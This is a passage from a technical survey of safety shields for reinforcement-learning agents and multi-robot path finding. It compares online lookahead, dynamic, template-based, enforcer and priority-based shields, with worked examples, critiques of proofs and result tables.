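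A shield that allows only "halt" meets any limit but is useless, so Baheri and Wei want to forbid as little as possible. Checking every combination of forbidden actions would take too long, so they use a greedy method that forbids one action at a time until the certified risk is within the limit. At each step, it picks the action whose removal reduces risk the most relative to how often a reference agent uses that action to complete tasks. Minimising only the number of forbidden actions would favour blocking the agent's first moves, which makes the start safe but prevents any work. Weighting by use tends to block the moves that lead directly into danger. The method always finds a shield within the limit, though not necessarily the least restrictive one.

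In tests with seven controllers, six of them based on open-weight language models, no harmful outcomes occurred in 1,050 shielded episodes. If the episodes were independent and equally risky, this result would still be compatible with a risk of about 0.3% per episode. In a simulated file system, the shield also stayed within its limit despite a danger that never appeared in the logs. A comparison method that relied on the observed frequencies wrongly certified the same system as safe.

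The guarantee requires the designer to list every possible result of each call and to choose facts that capture everything relevant to what happens next. Baheri and Wei calculate the effect of small errors in those facts. If the rest of the conversation can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the limit for a task with T calls rises by up to Tη/2. With 20 calls and η = 0.01, that adds up to 10 percentage points, which could be far more than the original limit. Halting must also be safe, and it may not be if an agent stops halfway through moving a database.

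## Computing the shield during operation by looking a few steps ahead

Jansen and colleagues spent about five and a half hours computing the shield for their largest Pac-Man maze, because it had to cover situations that most games never reach. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) moved this computation to run time. Its shield calculates risks only for the next decision and only a limited number of steps ahead.

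### Using the time between two decisions

The method suits agents that do not have to decide at every step. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a service robot that inspects machines in a factory while transport robots carry parts through the same narrow corridors. The service robot chooses a direction only at corners and crossings. If the next corridor is four cells long, the shield can use the time the robot takes to make those four moves to compute which exits at the far end are too risky.

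The shield controls only the service robot. For each transport robot, the designer supplies the probability of each route it might take from each crossing, based on knowledge of the factory or on observation. The computation then has three steps:

1. When the service robot enters a corridor, the shield builds a model of all positions that the robots could reach before the service robot arrives at the far end and in the h steps after that.
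2. For each exit, it computes the risk of a collision within this model, assuming that the service robot takes that exit and then acts as safely as possible.
3. When the service robot arrives, the shield blocks every exit whose risk is too high compared with that of the safest exit.

The last step uses Jansen and colleagues' rule, with a factor δ between 0 and 1. The designer can also set a fixed limit on risk. If no exit meets that limit, the shield allows only the safest one. The robot therefore always has an exit to take, although even the safest may be dangerous.

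The risks change when another robot makes a choice. Suppose a transport robot has a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, and that it will collide with the service robot if both enter the same corridor. The risk is then 70% on the left and 30% on the right. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks the left corridor, because half of 70% is more than 30%. If the transport robot then turns right, the service robot can enter only the right corridor, where a collision is certain. To avoid this, the shield recomputes the risks after each choice by another robot if enough time remains. Here, the update opens the left corridor and blocks the right one.

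### Computing times in the game Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent does the same. A snake loses if it runs into the other snake or its own body. The shield had to choose between corridors before the snake reached the next crossing.

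They timed 200 shield computations on a laptop for each lookahead from 10 to 29 steps:

| Steps ahead | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
| 20 | Under 1 s | About 3 s |
| Close to 30 | Over 10 s | Minutes |

The time grows exponentially with the lookahead. Könighofer and colleagues compare these figures with the roughly six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed for a lookahead of 10 steps on a similarly large map. But those six hours produced a shield for every position in the maze, while the online shield must be recomputed at each decision. At one second per decision, this also adds up to six hours after 21,600 decisions, so a long training run on a single map might need less computation with a shield computed in advance. The online method has a clearer advantage when the map is too large to analyse in full, changes over time or is unknown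 beforehand.

All the tests had a single opponent, so they do not show how computing time depends on the number of other agents. Könighofer and colleagues give only an upper limit on the size of the model. For two snakes of length l, it is proportional to

h · lᵃ · lᵇ,

where a and b are the numbers of crossings that each snake can reach within h steps. Every further snake adds another factor of this kind. For a snake of length 10 that can reach three crossings, the factor is 1,000. The real growth may be much slower, since increasing the length of the snakes from 10 to 15 hardly changed the measured times.

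Because the method has no upper limit on computing time, the agent must be able to wait safely if it reaches a crossing before the shield has finished. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the average time between decisions is longer than the average computing time. If the agent decided at every step, the shield would have almost no time to compute, and the model would also become much larger.

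### Safety and reward in Snake

The first test used a simple learner that based its decisions only on the distance to the next apple. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, it never lost a training game through a collision. After training, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games, while the unshielded agent won 54. The gap is partly due to the weak learner, which had no information about where the other snake was.

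In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues repeated the experiment with deep Q-networks that received the whole map as input. They also tested "informed" shields, which gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every blocked action, even if it had not proposed that action. One agent earned a large reward for winning, including by cutting off the other snake, which meant taking risks. The table shows its average reward and its wins in 1,000 games after training. The percentages are the risk limits during training. The shield used after training had a limit of 1%.

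| Training | Reward / wins without a shield | Reward / wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 / 870 | 95.97 / 913 |
| Shield, 1% | 39.06 / 698 | 93.26 / 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 60.28 / 776 | 97.50 / 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 45.05 / 741 | 96.89 / 925 |

With a shield, the snake never lost by colliding, and all four policies won about equally often. Training without a shield and adding one afterwards worked almost as well as training with one, so using the shield during training is worthwhile mainly if crashes at that stage are harmful or faster learning matters.

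When run without a shield, the policy trained without one did best. The agents trained with an ordinary shield had never experienced the collisions it prevented. The penalties from informed shields helped, but not enough to match that policy. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties may be harder to learn from because they apply to actions that could lead to a collision several steps later, rather than to the action that causes it.

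When a more cautious agent that focused on apples was trained with the informed shield, a 1% limit on risk led to slightly lower rewards than a 50% limit, because the stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small chance of a collision. This gave the opponent time to finish first.

### Shields that merge and split

Xiao and colleagues use lookahead to shield several learning agents that choose actions at every step. The dynamic shields move with the agents instead of covering fixed regions, so agents no longer have to wait at the borders between regions.

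At first, each agent has its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. At every step, the algorithm groups agents that are close together. If a group is the same as before and its shield has not expired, the agents keep that shield; otherwise, the algorithm computes a new one. Shields therefore merge when agents approach each other and split when they move apart. The algorithm also recomputes a shield when an agent tries to leave the states the shield covers.

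In the six-cell corridor, for example, fixed regions made blue wait behind orange at the border. With dynamic shields, the two agents are close enough to share a shield, which checks both moves together and lets both agents move right.

To build a k-step shield, Xiao and colleagues add a step counter to the usual safety game and stop the game after k steps. This is equivalent to stopping the removal algorithm early. If Wᵢ is the set of states that remain after i rounds, the agents can stay safe for at least i more steps from any state in Wᵢ. A lookahead of k steps therefore allows the actions

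σₖ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wₖ₋₁ },

because the proposed action takes one step and leaves k − 1 steps to check. The saving comes from examining only the states that the agents can reach in that time.

If all agents gather in one place, however, their shields merge into a central shield, so even a short lookahead could take too long. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this effect and leave an analysis of computing time to future work.

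### Tests on grids and with moving particles

On the grid maps, four agents had to reach separate targets. Xiao and colleagues give the number of maps as six in some places and four in others. Agents with dynamic shields had no collisions during training and eventually reached their targets in about as few steps as agents without shields.

The two particle tasks were harder because the agents had momentum and the space was unbounded. In "spread", the agents cooperated to reach their targets. In "adversary", three quarters of the agents tried to reach a target while misleading the rest about which one it was. The "stay" action kept an agent moving at its current speed, and the "brake" action slowed it until it stopped.

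The table shows average test rewards for agents trained with MADDPG. The middle column is for a control barrier function, a formula that limits how an agent may move as it approaches danger.

| Task and number of agents | Dynamic shields | Barrier function | Safety penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 |
| Spread, 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 |
| Spread, 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 |
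| Adversary, 4 | −25 | −23 | −30 |
| Adversary, 8 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Adversary, 12 | 21 | 18 | 16 |

Agents with dynamic shields or barrier functions had no collisions in these tests. With penalties alone, the average number of collisions in the adversary task rose from 1.1 with four agents to 43.5 with twelve. Xiao and colleagues conclude that dynamic shields gain an advantage over barrier functions as the number of agents grows. The averages are consistent with this conclusion, but the differences between them are no larger than the reported variation between test runs. The evidence that both methods prevented collisions is much stronger.

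### Learning the model that the shield uses

In these tests, the shields had a correct model of how the agents move. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an agent's next position from its current position, velocity and action. The shield used these predictions to look ahead, so the designer did not have to write the equations of motion.

The agents first collected training data for the network by acting at random in 300,000 simulated runs. They did this without a shield, which did not exist yet.

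With the learned model, the agents were no longer perfectly safe. Their safety rate, evidently the share of steps without a collision, stayed above 90%, which still allows collisions in nearly one step out of ten. When the number of agents rose from four to eight, the rate fell by no more than 5%, compared with 10% in one task and 20% in the other for agents without shields.

Prediction errors are one likely cause of the loss of safety, since a small error in the first predicted step can grow in later steps. Xiao and colleagues do not analyse how such errors affect the guarantee. They also removed the "brake" action for this experiment, so part of the loss may come from the agents' reduced ability to stop.

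### Why k safe steps may not be enough

Both methods can let an agent enter a state where it is safe for now but can no longer avoid a breach. If the car from the single-agent example keeps its speed at (5, 3), it moves to (2, 3). Even if it brakes from then on, it hits the wall at the third step. A shield that looks two steps ahead therefore lets the car keep its speed, while one that looks three steps ahead makes it brake.

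Once the car reaches (2, 3), the two-step shield finds no action that stays safe for two steps. A shield like that of Könighofer and colleagues would still allow the safest action, but every action now leads to a crash. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend a lookahead longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, although this does not guarantee safety beyond the lookahead.

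Using the same shield for several steps can make the problem worse. Suppose the car is at (8, 3) when the algorithm builds a three-step shield and uses it until it expires. The car keeps its speed twice and reaches (2, 3), which the shield allows because only one of its three steps remains. A new three-step shield built at (5, 3) would have made the car brake.

Xiao and colleagues state that their method makes every step safe, but their proof covers only one shield at a time. It shows that the agents stay safe while that shield is in use, for at most k steps, but not that the next shield will start from a state where the agents still have a safe action. Their collision-free tests are good evidence that the lookahead was long enough for those tasks, though they do not fill this gap in the proof.

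The effect of lookahead length depends on the task. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared lookaheads of 6 to 200 steps in five environments. Length mattered most in the dangerous road and gravity well environments. In the other three, longer lookaheads hardly changed the share of unsafe episodes, which stayed at 8.2% to 8.3% for an aircraft avoiding another, 3.1% to 4.9% for an ant walking around a predator and 3.3% to 3.9% for an agent avoiding holes. Results from one environment are therefore a poor guide to the lookahead another needs.

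### Ending every plan in a safe state

One remedy is to look far enough ahead for the car to stop from any speed. If the car's speed after the proposed action is v, it needs v − 1 more moves before it can stop, so a lookahead of v steps detects every crash that the action makes unavoidable. With a top speed of 4, four steps are always enough, and the shield then allows the same actions as one computed from the whole winning region. A three-step lookahead would let a car at (9, 4) keep its speed and hit the wall at the fourth step.

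Another remedy is to require every plan to end in a state where the agent can remain safe forever, a requirement known in control theory as a terminal constraint. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that for a robot that can remain stopped among fixed obstacles, the simplest such states are those where it stands still without touching anything.

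Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) prove in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* that plans ending with the robot stopped can keep it safe indefinitely. Their filter predicts the result of the proposed action, then tries many random sequences of later actions. If it finds one that avoids collisions and ends with the robot stopped, it permits the action and stores the sequence. Otherwise, the robot takes the first action of the stored sequence, and the filter removes that action and adds "remain stopped" at the end. The robot always has a complete safe plan, provided that the filter found one at the first step and the model predicts the motion exactly.

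The plan still has to be longer than the time the robot needs to stop under maximum braking, as Park and colleagues note. If it is too short, the filter stays safe but becomes very restrictive. Suppose the car's plans may have only two steps, including the proposed action, and must end with the car at speed 0. From speed 1, the car could not speed up to 2, because it would then need two more steps to stop. It could never move faster than one cell per step, even on an empty road. Park and colleagues' filter can also block a safe action if none of the sequences it tries is safe, although trying more sequences makes this less likely.

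Stopping is not always a safe end state. If Könighofer and colleagues' service robot stopped in a narrow corridor, a transport robot could still run into it. The snakes in their game cannot stop. Stopping is safer when all agents have shields, because each plan could end with the agents stopped in different places.

When a robot can see only part of its surroundings, something may also appear later that makes its planned stopping place unsafe. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore presents a filter that certifies safety only for a limited time, based on what the robot currently perceives. The paper compares this to dropping the terminal constraint and notes that having a safe plan now does not guarantee having one after the next sensor update.

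### Templates computed in advance and adapted while running

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The method analyses the whole model in advance, so the shield is not limited to looking a few steps ahead, but an operator can still adjust it while the agent runs. The shield also enforces liveness properties, such as "visit the charging station again and again".

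The analysis produces a strategy template, a set of simple conditions that describes infinitely many successful strategies at once. It needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. A template contains:

- unsafe actions, which the agent must never take;
- actions that the agent must eventually stop taking;
- groups of actions that make progress towards a goal. If the agent keeps returning to states where it could take an action from such a group, it must keep taking one.

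The learned policy gives each action a a probability μ(a), which the shield changes to

- 0 if the action is unsafe;
- μ(a) − γ · (number of times the agent has taken it) if the agent must eventually stop taking it;
- μ(a) + γ · (number of visits since the agent last took an action from the group) if it makes progress towards a goal.

The shield then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, removes actions whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ controls how strongly the shield intervenes.

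Suppose a robot at a crossing goes north, where it earns more reward, with 90% probability, and east, towards the charger, with 10% probability. With γ = 0.1, ten visits without going east raise the weight of "east" from 0.1 to 1.1. After rescaling, its probability is 1.1/2, or 55%. With θ = 0.05, the shield would remove "north" after 170 such visits and force the robot east. With γ = 1, it would do so after 17 visits. Once the robot goes east, the count starts again.

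Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent satisfies the specification from every state in the winning region. The guarantee covers either every run or all runs except a set with probability 0, depending on how the designer treats chance in the analysis. They also prove that if the whole model lies in the winning region, a small enough γ and θ keep the expected discounted reward as close as desired to that of the original policy. But a small γ can delay the visit to the charger. An operator could raise γ when the battery runs low, although a strict battery limit belongs in the safety specification.

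The operator can also add goals during operation by combining the new goals' templates with the existing one. If an action fails permanently, the shield marks it as unsafe and resolves any resulting conflicts. The guarantee still holds after the operator adds a goal only if the agent is in the combined winning region at that moment. For example, if a new wall appeared 2 cells ahead of the car while it was moving at speed 3, no template could prevent a crash.

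Anand and colleagues tested the method on 383 random grids, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. They first trained a robot to maximise its average reward, then used the shield to make it keep visiting a separate goal region. For comparison, they added small random changes to the original policy, so that the robot would sometimes reach the goal region by chance. Over 100,000 steps per grid, the shielded robots visited the region much more often than the comparison robots while earning a similar average reward. Raising γ increased the number of visits but lowered the reward, especially when the goal was far from the places with high rewards.

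In a second test, the shield guided a simulated lunar lander to its landing pad. The lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the pad. These results show that the method can control the balance between reward and progress towards a goal. The tools for the two closest methods, including Könighofer and colleagues' online shield, were not accessible for comparison, so it is unclear from these tests whether the method outperforms other shields.

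The tests also had only one controlled agent. Because the template covers the whole model, controlling several agents would reintroduce the exponential growth that run-time methods are meant to avoid.

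## On-board correction by priority and path search

Raju and colleagues avoid the exponential growth of a central shield by computing nothing until planned paths conflict. Each agent carries its own local shield, called an enforcer, and shares its planned path with nearby agents. If their paths would break the safety rule, one enforcer searches for a detour while the other agents keep to their plans.

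An enforcer corrects planned paths, whether they come from a person, a planning program or a learned policy. However, Raju and colleagues did not test the method on reinforcement learning, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues say it does not directly apply to several learning agents. One obstacle is that a learned policy usually picks one action at a time, so it has no path to share. A designer could produce a path by simulating the policy a few steps ahead, but an agent that explores at random would not keep to it.

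### Groups that share their plans

Agents move between the cells of a map. Each move takes one step and is deterministic. A planned path is a starting cell and a list of moves, and its last cell is the agent's goal.

Two agents can communicate if they are at most d cells apart, or if a chain of other agents connects them with no gap longer than d. In one example with d = 2, a red agent is at (2,5), a blue one at (2,7) and a green one at (4,7). Red and green are four cells apart, but blue is two cells from each, so all three form a communication group. Every agent in a group knows the next ℓ moves of all the others, where ℓ is the lookahead.

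Paths longer than ℓ moves are cut into blocks of ℓ, and the end of each block becomes a temporary goal. This restricts agents somewhat, because they must pass through each temporary goal even if a detour around it would be shorter.

The safety rule must be local, meaning that the whole system obeys it if every group does. "No two agents are in the same cell" is local because agents about to collide are always close together. The rule that only one drone in the warehouse may charge at a time is not local if the charging stations are far apart, and it can't be split between regions either. Raju and colleagues accept this restriction because guaranteeing arbitrary safety rules without global information is undecidable in general.

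### Searching over positions and times

When paths conflict, the agent with the lowest priority has to change its path first. Its enforcer builds a graph in which each node pairs a cell with a time. An edge leads from (v, t) to (v′, t + 1) if the agent can move from cell v to cell v′ in one step. If a higher-priority agent will be in cell v at time t, the enforcer removes all edges out of (v, t), so no path can continue through that node. It then looks for a path from the agent's current cell to its goal that takes at most k steps longer than the shortest route.

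In the main example, a blue agent plans to move left three times, from (4,2) to (1,2), and a green agent plans to move down three times, from (2,4) to (2,1). Both would be in cell (2,2) at step 2. Blue has lower priority, so its enforcer searches for a detour:

| Step | Green | Blue, original path | Blue, corrected path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,4) | (4,2) | (4,2) |
| 1 | (2,3) | (3,2) | (3,2) |
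| 2 | (2,2) | (2,2) | (3,3) |
| 3 | (2,1), goal | (1,2), goal | (2,3) |
| 4 | new path | | (1,3) |
| 5 | new path | | (1,2), goal |

Blue passes behind green and arrives two steps late. No shorter detour exists with these moves, because the only three-step route is the straight line and four moves on a grid cannot connect two cells that are three apart. If blue could also wait, it could pause at (3,2) for one step and arrive at step 4.

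With more agents, the enforcers act in order of priority, starting with the lowest. In another example, three agents would all reach cell (3,2) at step 2. The two with lower priority change their paths, which leaves the third without a conflict.

### Pushing other agents aside

If the search finds no path to the goal within the allowed length, the enforcer chooses a single move that keeps the agent safe. If no such move exists, it builds a second graph that includes cells occupied by other agents, except any occupied by the highest-priority agent. It searches this graph for the shortest path to a free cell, and every agent on that path moves one step along it.

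Suppose drone X is in cell 3 of an aisle and has to make way for a drone of the highest priority. Drones Y and Z are in cells 4 and 5, and cell 6 is free. X then moves to cell 4, Y to cell 5 and Z to cell 6, all in the same step.

This fallback weakens the claim that an enforcer changes only its own agent's path, since Y and Z move in response to a search on board X. They must receive X's instruction in time and follow it, even if they have higher priority than X.

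Raju and colleagues demonstrated the fallback in a three-dimensional simulation. Nine agents filled a 3 × 3 square, and the one in the centre had to get out. When the centre agent had the highest priority, the agents on its path moved out of its way. In a second demonstration, eight agents moved between buildings while keeping at least two units apart.

### Taking turns at the highest priority

With fixed priorities, the lowest-priority agent might have to take detours forever. The enforcers therefore change priorities whenever an agent reaches a goal. Each pair of agents, a and b, uses two flags that start at 0. When the flags are equal, a fixed initial ranking decides which agent has priority. If a reaches its goal after communicating with b, it sets its flag for b to 1, and b has priority over a while b's flag for a is 0. Once b also reaches its goal, the agents reset both flags to 0.

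In the crossing example, green reaches its goal at step 3, so blue gains priority and can finish its detour undisturbed. When blue arrives at step 5, the flags reset and green has priority again. The two agents need no information from anyone else to determine which of them has priority.

With three agents, however, these rules can produce a contradiction. Suppose the initial ranking is A, C, B, from highest to lowest, and the agents reach goals in the order A, B, A, C. A's second arrival sets its flag for B to 1, so B has priority over A. C's arrival resets the flags it shares with A and with B, so the initial ranking applies to those two pairs. A now has priority over C, C over B, and B over A, so no agent ranks highest.

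Raju and colleagues argue that the flags always give a consistent ranking, but their proof covers only the first time each agent reaches a goal. Ranking agents by a single number, such as the time since each last reached a goal, would prevent circular rankings.

### Four properties and their conditions

Raju and colleagues prove four properties of the enforcers. They assume that the ranking is consistent, that agents can wait in any cell, and that the map is 2-edge-connected, meaning that closing any single passage between two cells still leaves a route between all cells.

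- **Correctness.** The corrected paths obey the safety rule, and each agent keeps its original goal.
- **Minimal deviation.** An enforcer changes a path only if the agent is involved in a conflict.
- **Boundedness.** With n agents, corrections delay any agent by at most n²ℓ steps before it reaches its goal.
- **Completeness.** If a central shield could keep the agents safe with at most ℓ corrections in a row, the enforcers can keep them safe too.

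Minimal deviation does not guarantee the shortest overall delay. The agent with the lowest priority must give way even if its detour takes ten steps and another agent could resolve the conflict by waiting one step. The minimum-cost shields of Bharadwaj and colleagues compare such options, but they need a central game to do so.

The bound on delays comes from a worst case in which an agent starts with the lowest priority. Other agents may push an agent up to nℓ steps from its goal. The agent with the lowest priority may have to wait until each of the n − 1 others has ranked highest and travelled that far, and then it has to cover the same distance itself:

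(n − 1) · nℓ + nℓ = n²ℓ.

The paper's introduction describes this bound as linear in the number of agents, but the bound derived in the proof is quadratic. For the two agents in the crossing example, with a lookahead of 3, the bound is 12 steps. For 50 agents with a lookahead of 10, it is 25,000 steps, or about seven hours at one step per second. The bound therefore rules out endless delays but is too loose to predict how long a delivery will take.

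A separate theorem shows that, for fixed ℓ and k, an enforcer needs time at most proportional to n² to correct its agent's path. The proof assumes a search graph with n(ℓ + k) nodes and up to n searches per agent. An agent may have to search again because the lowest-priority agent plans first, and a higher-priority agent's later change can invalidate the lower one's detour. If the agents planned from highest priority to lowest, each would need to plan only once.

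### Computing times for up to 60 agents

Raju and colleagues tested collision avoidance on square grids with random paths, using a Python program on a laptop-class processor. The table shows some of their results. The last two columns give the total time all affected enforcers needed to resolve one conflict, in the best and worst cases.

| Agents | Grid | ℓ | k | Nodes in central game | Nodes in search graph | Best case | Worst case |
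|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 5 | 5 | 10¹¹ | 30 | 0.092 s | 0.276 s |
| 3 | 50 × 50 | 5 | 5 | 10¹⁹ | 30 | 0.092 s | 0.276 s |
| 5 | 10 × 10 | 5 | 5 | 10²⁵ | 50 | 0.2 s | 1 s |
| 20 | 50 × 50 | 5 | 5 | 10¹²⁸ | 200 | 0.42 s | 8.4 s |
| 20 | 50 × 50 | 10 | 5 | 10¹⁸⁸ | 300 | 1.29 s | 25.8 s |
| 30 | 50 × 50 | 10 | 5 | 10²⁸² | 450 | 1.62 s | 48.6 s |
| 40 | 50 × 50 | 10 | 5 | not given | 600 | 1.64 s | 65.6 s |
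| 50 | 50 × 50 | 10 | 5 | not given | 750 | 1.67 s | 83.5 s |
| 60 | 50 × 50 | 10 | 5 | not given | 900 | 1.70 s | 102 s |

Grid size did not affect computing time, because an enforcer examines only what can happen in the next few steps. With 20 agents, increasing the lookahead from 5 to 10 steps tripled the time.

Comparing 300 nodes with 10¹⁸⁸ overstates the advantage of run-time search. The larger figure matches a game that tracks each agent's next ten moves as well as its position. A central shield could prevent collisions by tracking positions alone, which gives 2,500²⁰, or about 10⁶⁸, arrangements. The smaller figure equals the number of agents times ℓ + k, but the search graph described in the paper has a node for every cell at every time step, or about 40,000 nodes. On open ground, an agent can reach at most 2,736 of these within 15 steps. Run-time search still scales much better,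 because even 40,000 nodes are easy to search, while 10⁶⁸ arrangements are too many for a central shield to handle.

In every row of the table, the worst-case time equals the best-case time multiplied by the number of agents, which suggests that Raju and colleagues calculated the worst-case times instead of measuring them. These times apply when all agents are in one group and all interfere with each other. Most conflicts in a large warehouse would involve only a few robots and take less time to resolve.

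### Two robots approaching head-on

Whether these delays are acceptable depends on how much warning the agents get. In the tests, the communication range equalled the lookahead, so it was 10 cells in the largest tests. Two robots driving towards each other at one cell per step close the gap by two cells per step. If they come into range 10 cells apart, they enter the same cell on their fifth move. If the gap is an odd number of cells, they first come into range at 9 cells and try to swap places on their fifth move. In both cases, one of them needs a new path before the fifth move.

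If cells are one metre wide and robots move at one metre per second, that leaves four seconds. For 50 agents, the best-case time of 1.67 seconds fits within this limit, but the worst-case time of 83.5 seconds is longer than a robot would need to cross the whole 50-metre grid. At 10 metres per second, the robots would have 0.4 seconds, which is too short even for the best case with 20 or more agents.

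A longer communication range would help, because two agents approaching each other must be able to communicate from 2ℓ cells apart to detect every conflict within the next ℓ steps. The paper requires the range to be greater than k and k to be at least ℓ, so no test with the range equal to the lookahead can meet both conditions.

Robots that can stop safely may wait for the result, and a hovering drone can do the same if its battery lasts. But in the worst case, one conflict would stop 50 robots for over a minute. The method as tested is therefore plausible for slow robots in sparse traffic, but not for cars or aeroplanes.

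### Motion, messages and maps

Brorholt and colleagues raise similar criticisms, saying that computing paths online "may be slow" and that the method makes strong assumptions, including deterministic motion and immediate communication.

If motion is uncertain, another agent may leave its planned path, so an enforcer cannot mark only the cells on that path as occupied. Suppose wind can push a drone off course by up to one cell per step. After ten steps, the drone may be up to ten cells from its planned position, in any of 221 cells. An enforcer that avoided all of them would often find no path, but it could not guarantee safety if it ignored the wind.

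The method assumes that messages arrive before any agent moves, even when they pass through a long chain of agents. The tests did not examine this, because the simulated agents exchanged information through shared memory. The method also assumes that the messages are true. If a faulty robot announced a left turn but went straight, another robot might take a detour into its path.

The model requires agents to be able to wait, so it excludes aeroplanes and is unrealistic for fast cars, which need several steps to stop. A short lookahead is less dangerous for agents that can stop within one step than for the car approaching a wall.

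The condition on the map excludes dead ends and single-lane connections. In a six-cell corridor, for example, two robots travelling in opposite directions cannot pass, so rotating their priorities would not get both to their goals. A warehouse could meet the condition if every aisle were part of a loop. Pushing agents aside also requires a free cell somewhere.

The safety rule in the tests forbids two agents from sharing a cell but not from swapping cells. To prevent swaps, the search graph must leave out the move from cell v to cell v′ in any step where an agent with higher priority will move from v′ to v.

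### Faster corrections, one step at a time

At about the same time, Okumura, Machida and colleagues combined rotating priorities and pushing in a much faster algorithm, PIBT, which plans only the next step (*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, 2019). Agents choose their moves in order of priority, highest first. If an agent chooses a cell occupied by a lower-priority agent, the lower one temporarily inherits the higher one's priority and has to move away, perhaps by pushing a third. If the lower agent cannot move or stay without a collision, the first agent tries its next-best move.

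Each agent's priority is a number that rises by 1 at every step and drops to a unique starting value between 0 and 1 when the agent reaches its goal, so no two agents ever have the same priority. The algorithm also forbids two agents from swapping cells. Okumura and colleagues prove that every agent reaches its goal in finite time, however many agents there are, if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop. On a map where all passages are two-way, this condition is equivalent to the one Raju and colleagues use. The proof does not guarantee that all agents will be at their goals at the same time.

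*Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned this algorithm into a shield for learned policies. In multi-agent path finding (MAPF), many agents must reach their goals without colliding. Earlier shields made colliding agents wait. Each wait could cause another collision, which led to more waiting and often to deadlock. The new shield, CS-PIBT, uses the probabilities the policy gives to all five moves, so an agent that cannot take its first choice can take its second or third.

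They tested this with MAGAT, a neural network trained to imitate a planning program. On a 32 × 32 map with 10% obstacles, the share of tests in which all agents reached their goals was:

| Agents | Colliding agents wait | Priority-based shield |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% |

Both columns use the same network, so the improvement comes from the shield. For 200 agents, each correction took about 3 milliseconds in Python and 0.05 milliseconds in a C++ version used with a simpler network. Priority-based correction can therefore avoid the long delays that Raju and colleagues reported, although this shield chooses a single step instead of a complete detour.

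The shield prevents collisions but does not guarantee progress. PIBT's proof of progress depends on the highest-priority agent heading for its goal, and a learned policy may prefer other moves. Veerapaneni and colleagues observed pairs of agents moving back and forth between the same cells. This happened less often when the shield sampled the order of moves from the policy's probabilities instead of always trying the most likely move first.

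Liang, Veerapaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time LaCAM for Real-Time MAPF*, restored a guarantee of progress by adding memory. Their central planner records which arrangements of agents it has examined. If the search returns to one of them, it must try a different next step, so it cannot repeat a loop forever. The planner can stop after a fraction of a millisecond, let the agents take one step and continue where it left off. If a solution exists, the agents eventually reach their goals, but by longer routes. With limits of 0.1 milliseconds or less per step, routes on two of the maps were 10 to 100 times longer than with unlimited planning time. The method also worked with a learned policy and improved on the priority-based shield alone.

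*Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) says that several recent studies use PIBT-based shields. But *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) reports that one learned policy did worse with such a shield on mazes with few agents. This may be because the shield's corrections led to behaviour unlike anything in the policy's training. The paper also warns that comparisons between shielded policies can be misleading, because much of the success may come from the shield.

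### Reinforcement learning with a million agents

Later work in this line also uses reinforcement learning. In *Decentralized Master-Mind*, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy to imitate expert paths and then improved it by reinforcement learning. Before each step, neighbouring agents exchange and revise their intended moves several times, without any ranking of the agents. With a collision shield, the system solved 1,598 of 1,600 benchmark tasks. The policy also solved all tested maps with obstacles and more than a million agents.

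In one experiment, two agents meet in a narrow corridor where exactly one should go first. Policies that choose each agent's move separately picked a workable pair of moves about half the time. The new policy did so 94.8% of the time with four rounds of exchange and 99.9% with twelve. This greatly reduces the number of conflicts a shield has to resolve, but it does not guarantee safety, since a 0.1% failure rate would still mean many conflicts among a million agents.

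Other work relaxes individual assumptions. *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) extends PIBT to agents whose moves take different amounts of time. Yang and Yoshida's shields need no communication between agents, but sometimes no available action is certain to be safe. Dynamic shields, which Xiao and colleagues tested on agents with momentum, account for agents that need several steps to stop, but only within the shields' lookahead.

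The fast priority-based methods still assume that a move ends in the planned cell. Because they plan again after every step, a slip does not invalidate a long path, but it can cause a collision. Veerapaneni and colleagues point out that a realistic warehouse robot would need at least four numbers to describe its state: two for position, one for direction and one for speed. A shield for such a robot has to ensure that the robot can still brake or turn in time, and checking for free cells at the next step is not enough to ensure this.

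## Backup controllers and barrier functions

Model predictive shielding gives a robot a backup policy, a simple controller such as braking to a stop, and lets the learned policy act only while the backup could still bring the robot to safety. The shield needs no winning region because it checks a single state at each step by simulation. Osbert Bastani introduced the method for single robots in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), and *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) extended it to teams.

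### Checking that the robots can still stop

In a stable state, the robots can stay safe forever by doing something simple. For the wheeled robots that Zhang and colleagues simulated, this means standing still without touching anything. A state is recoverable if the backup policy leads from it to a stable state without a collision on the way. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates one step with the learned action.
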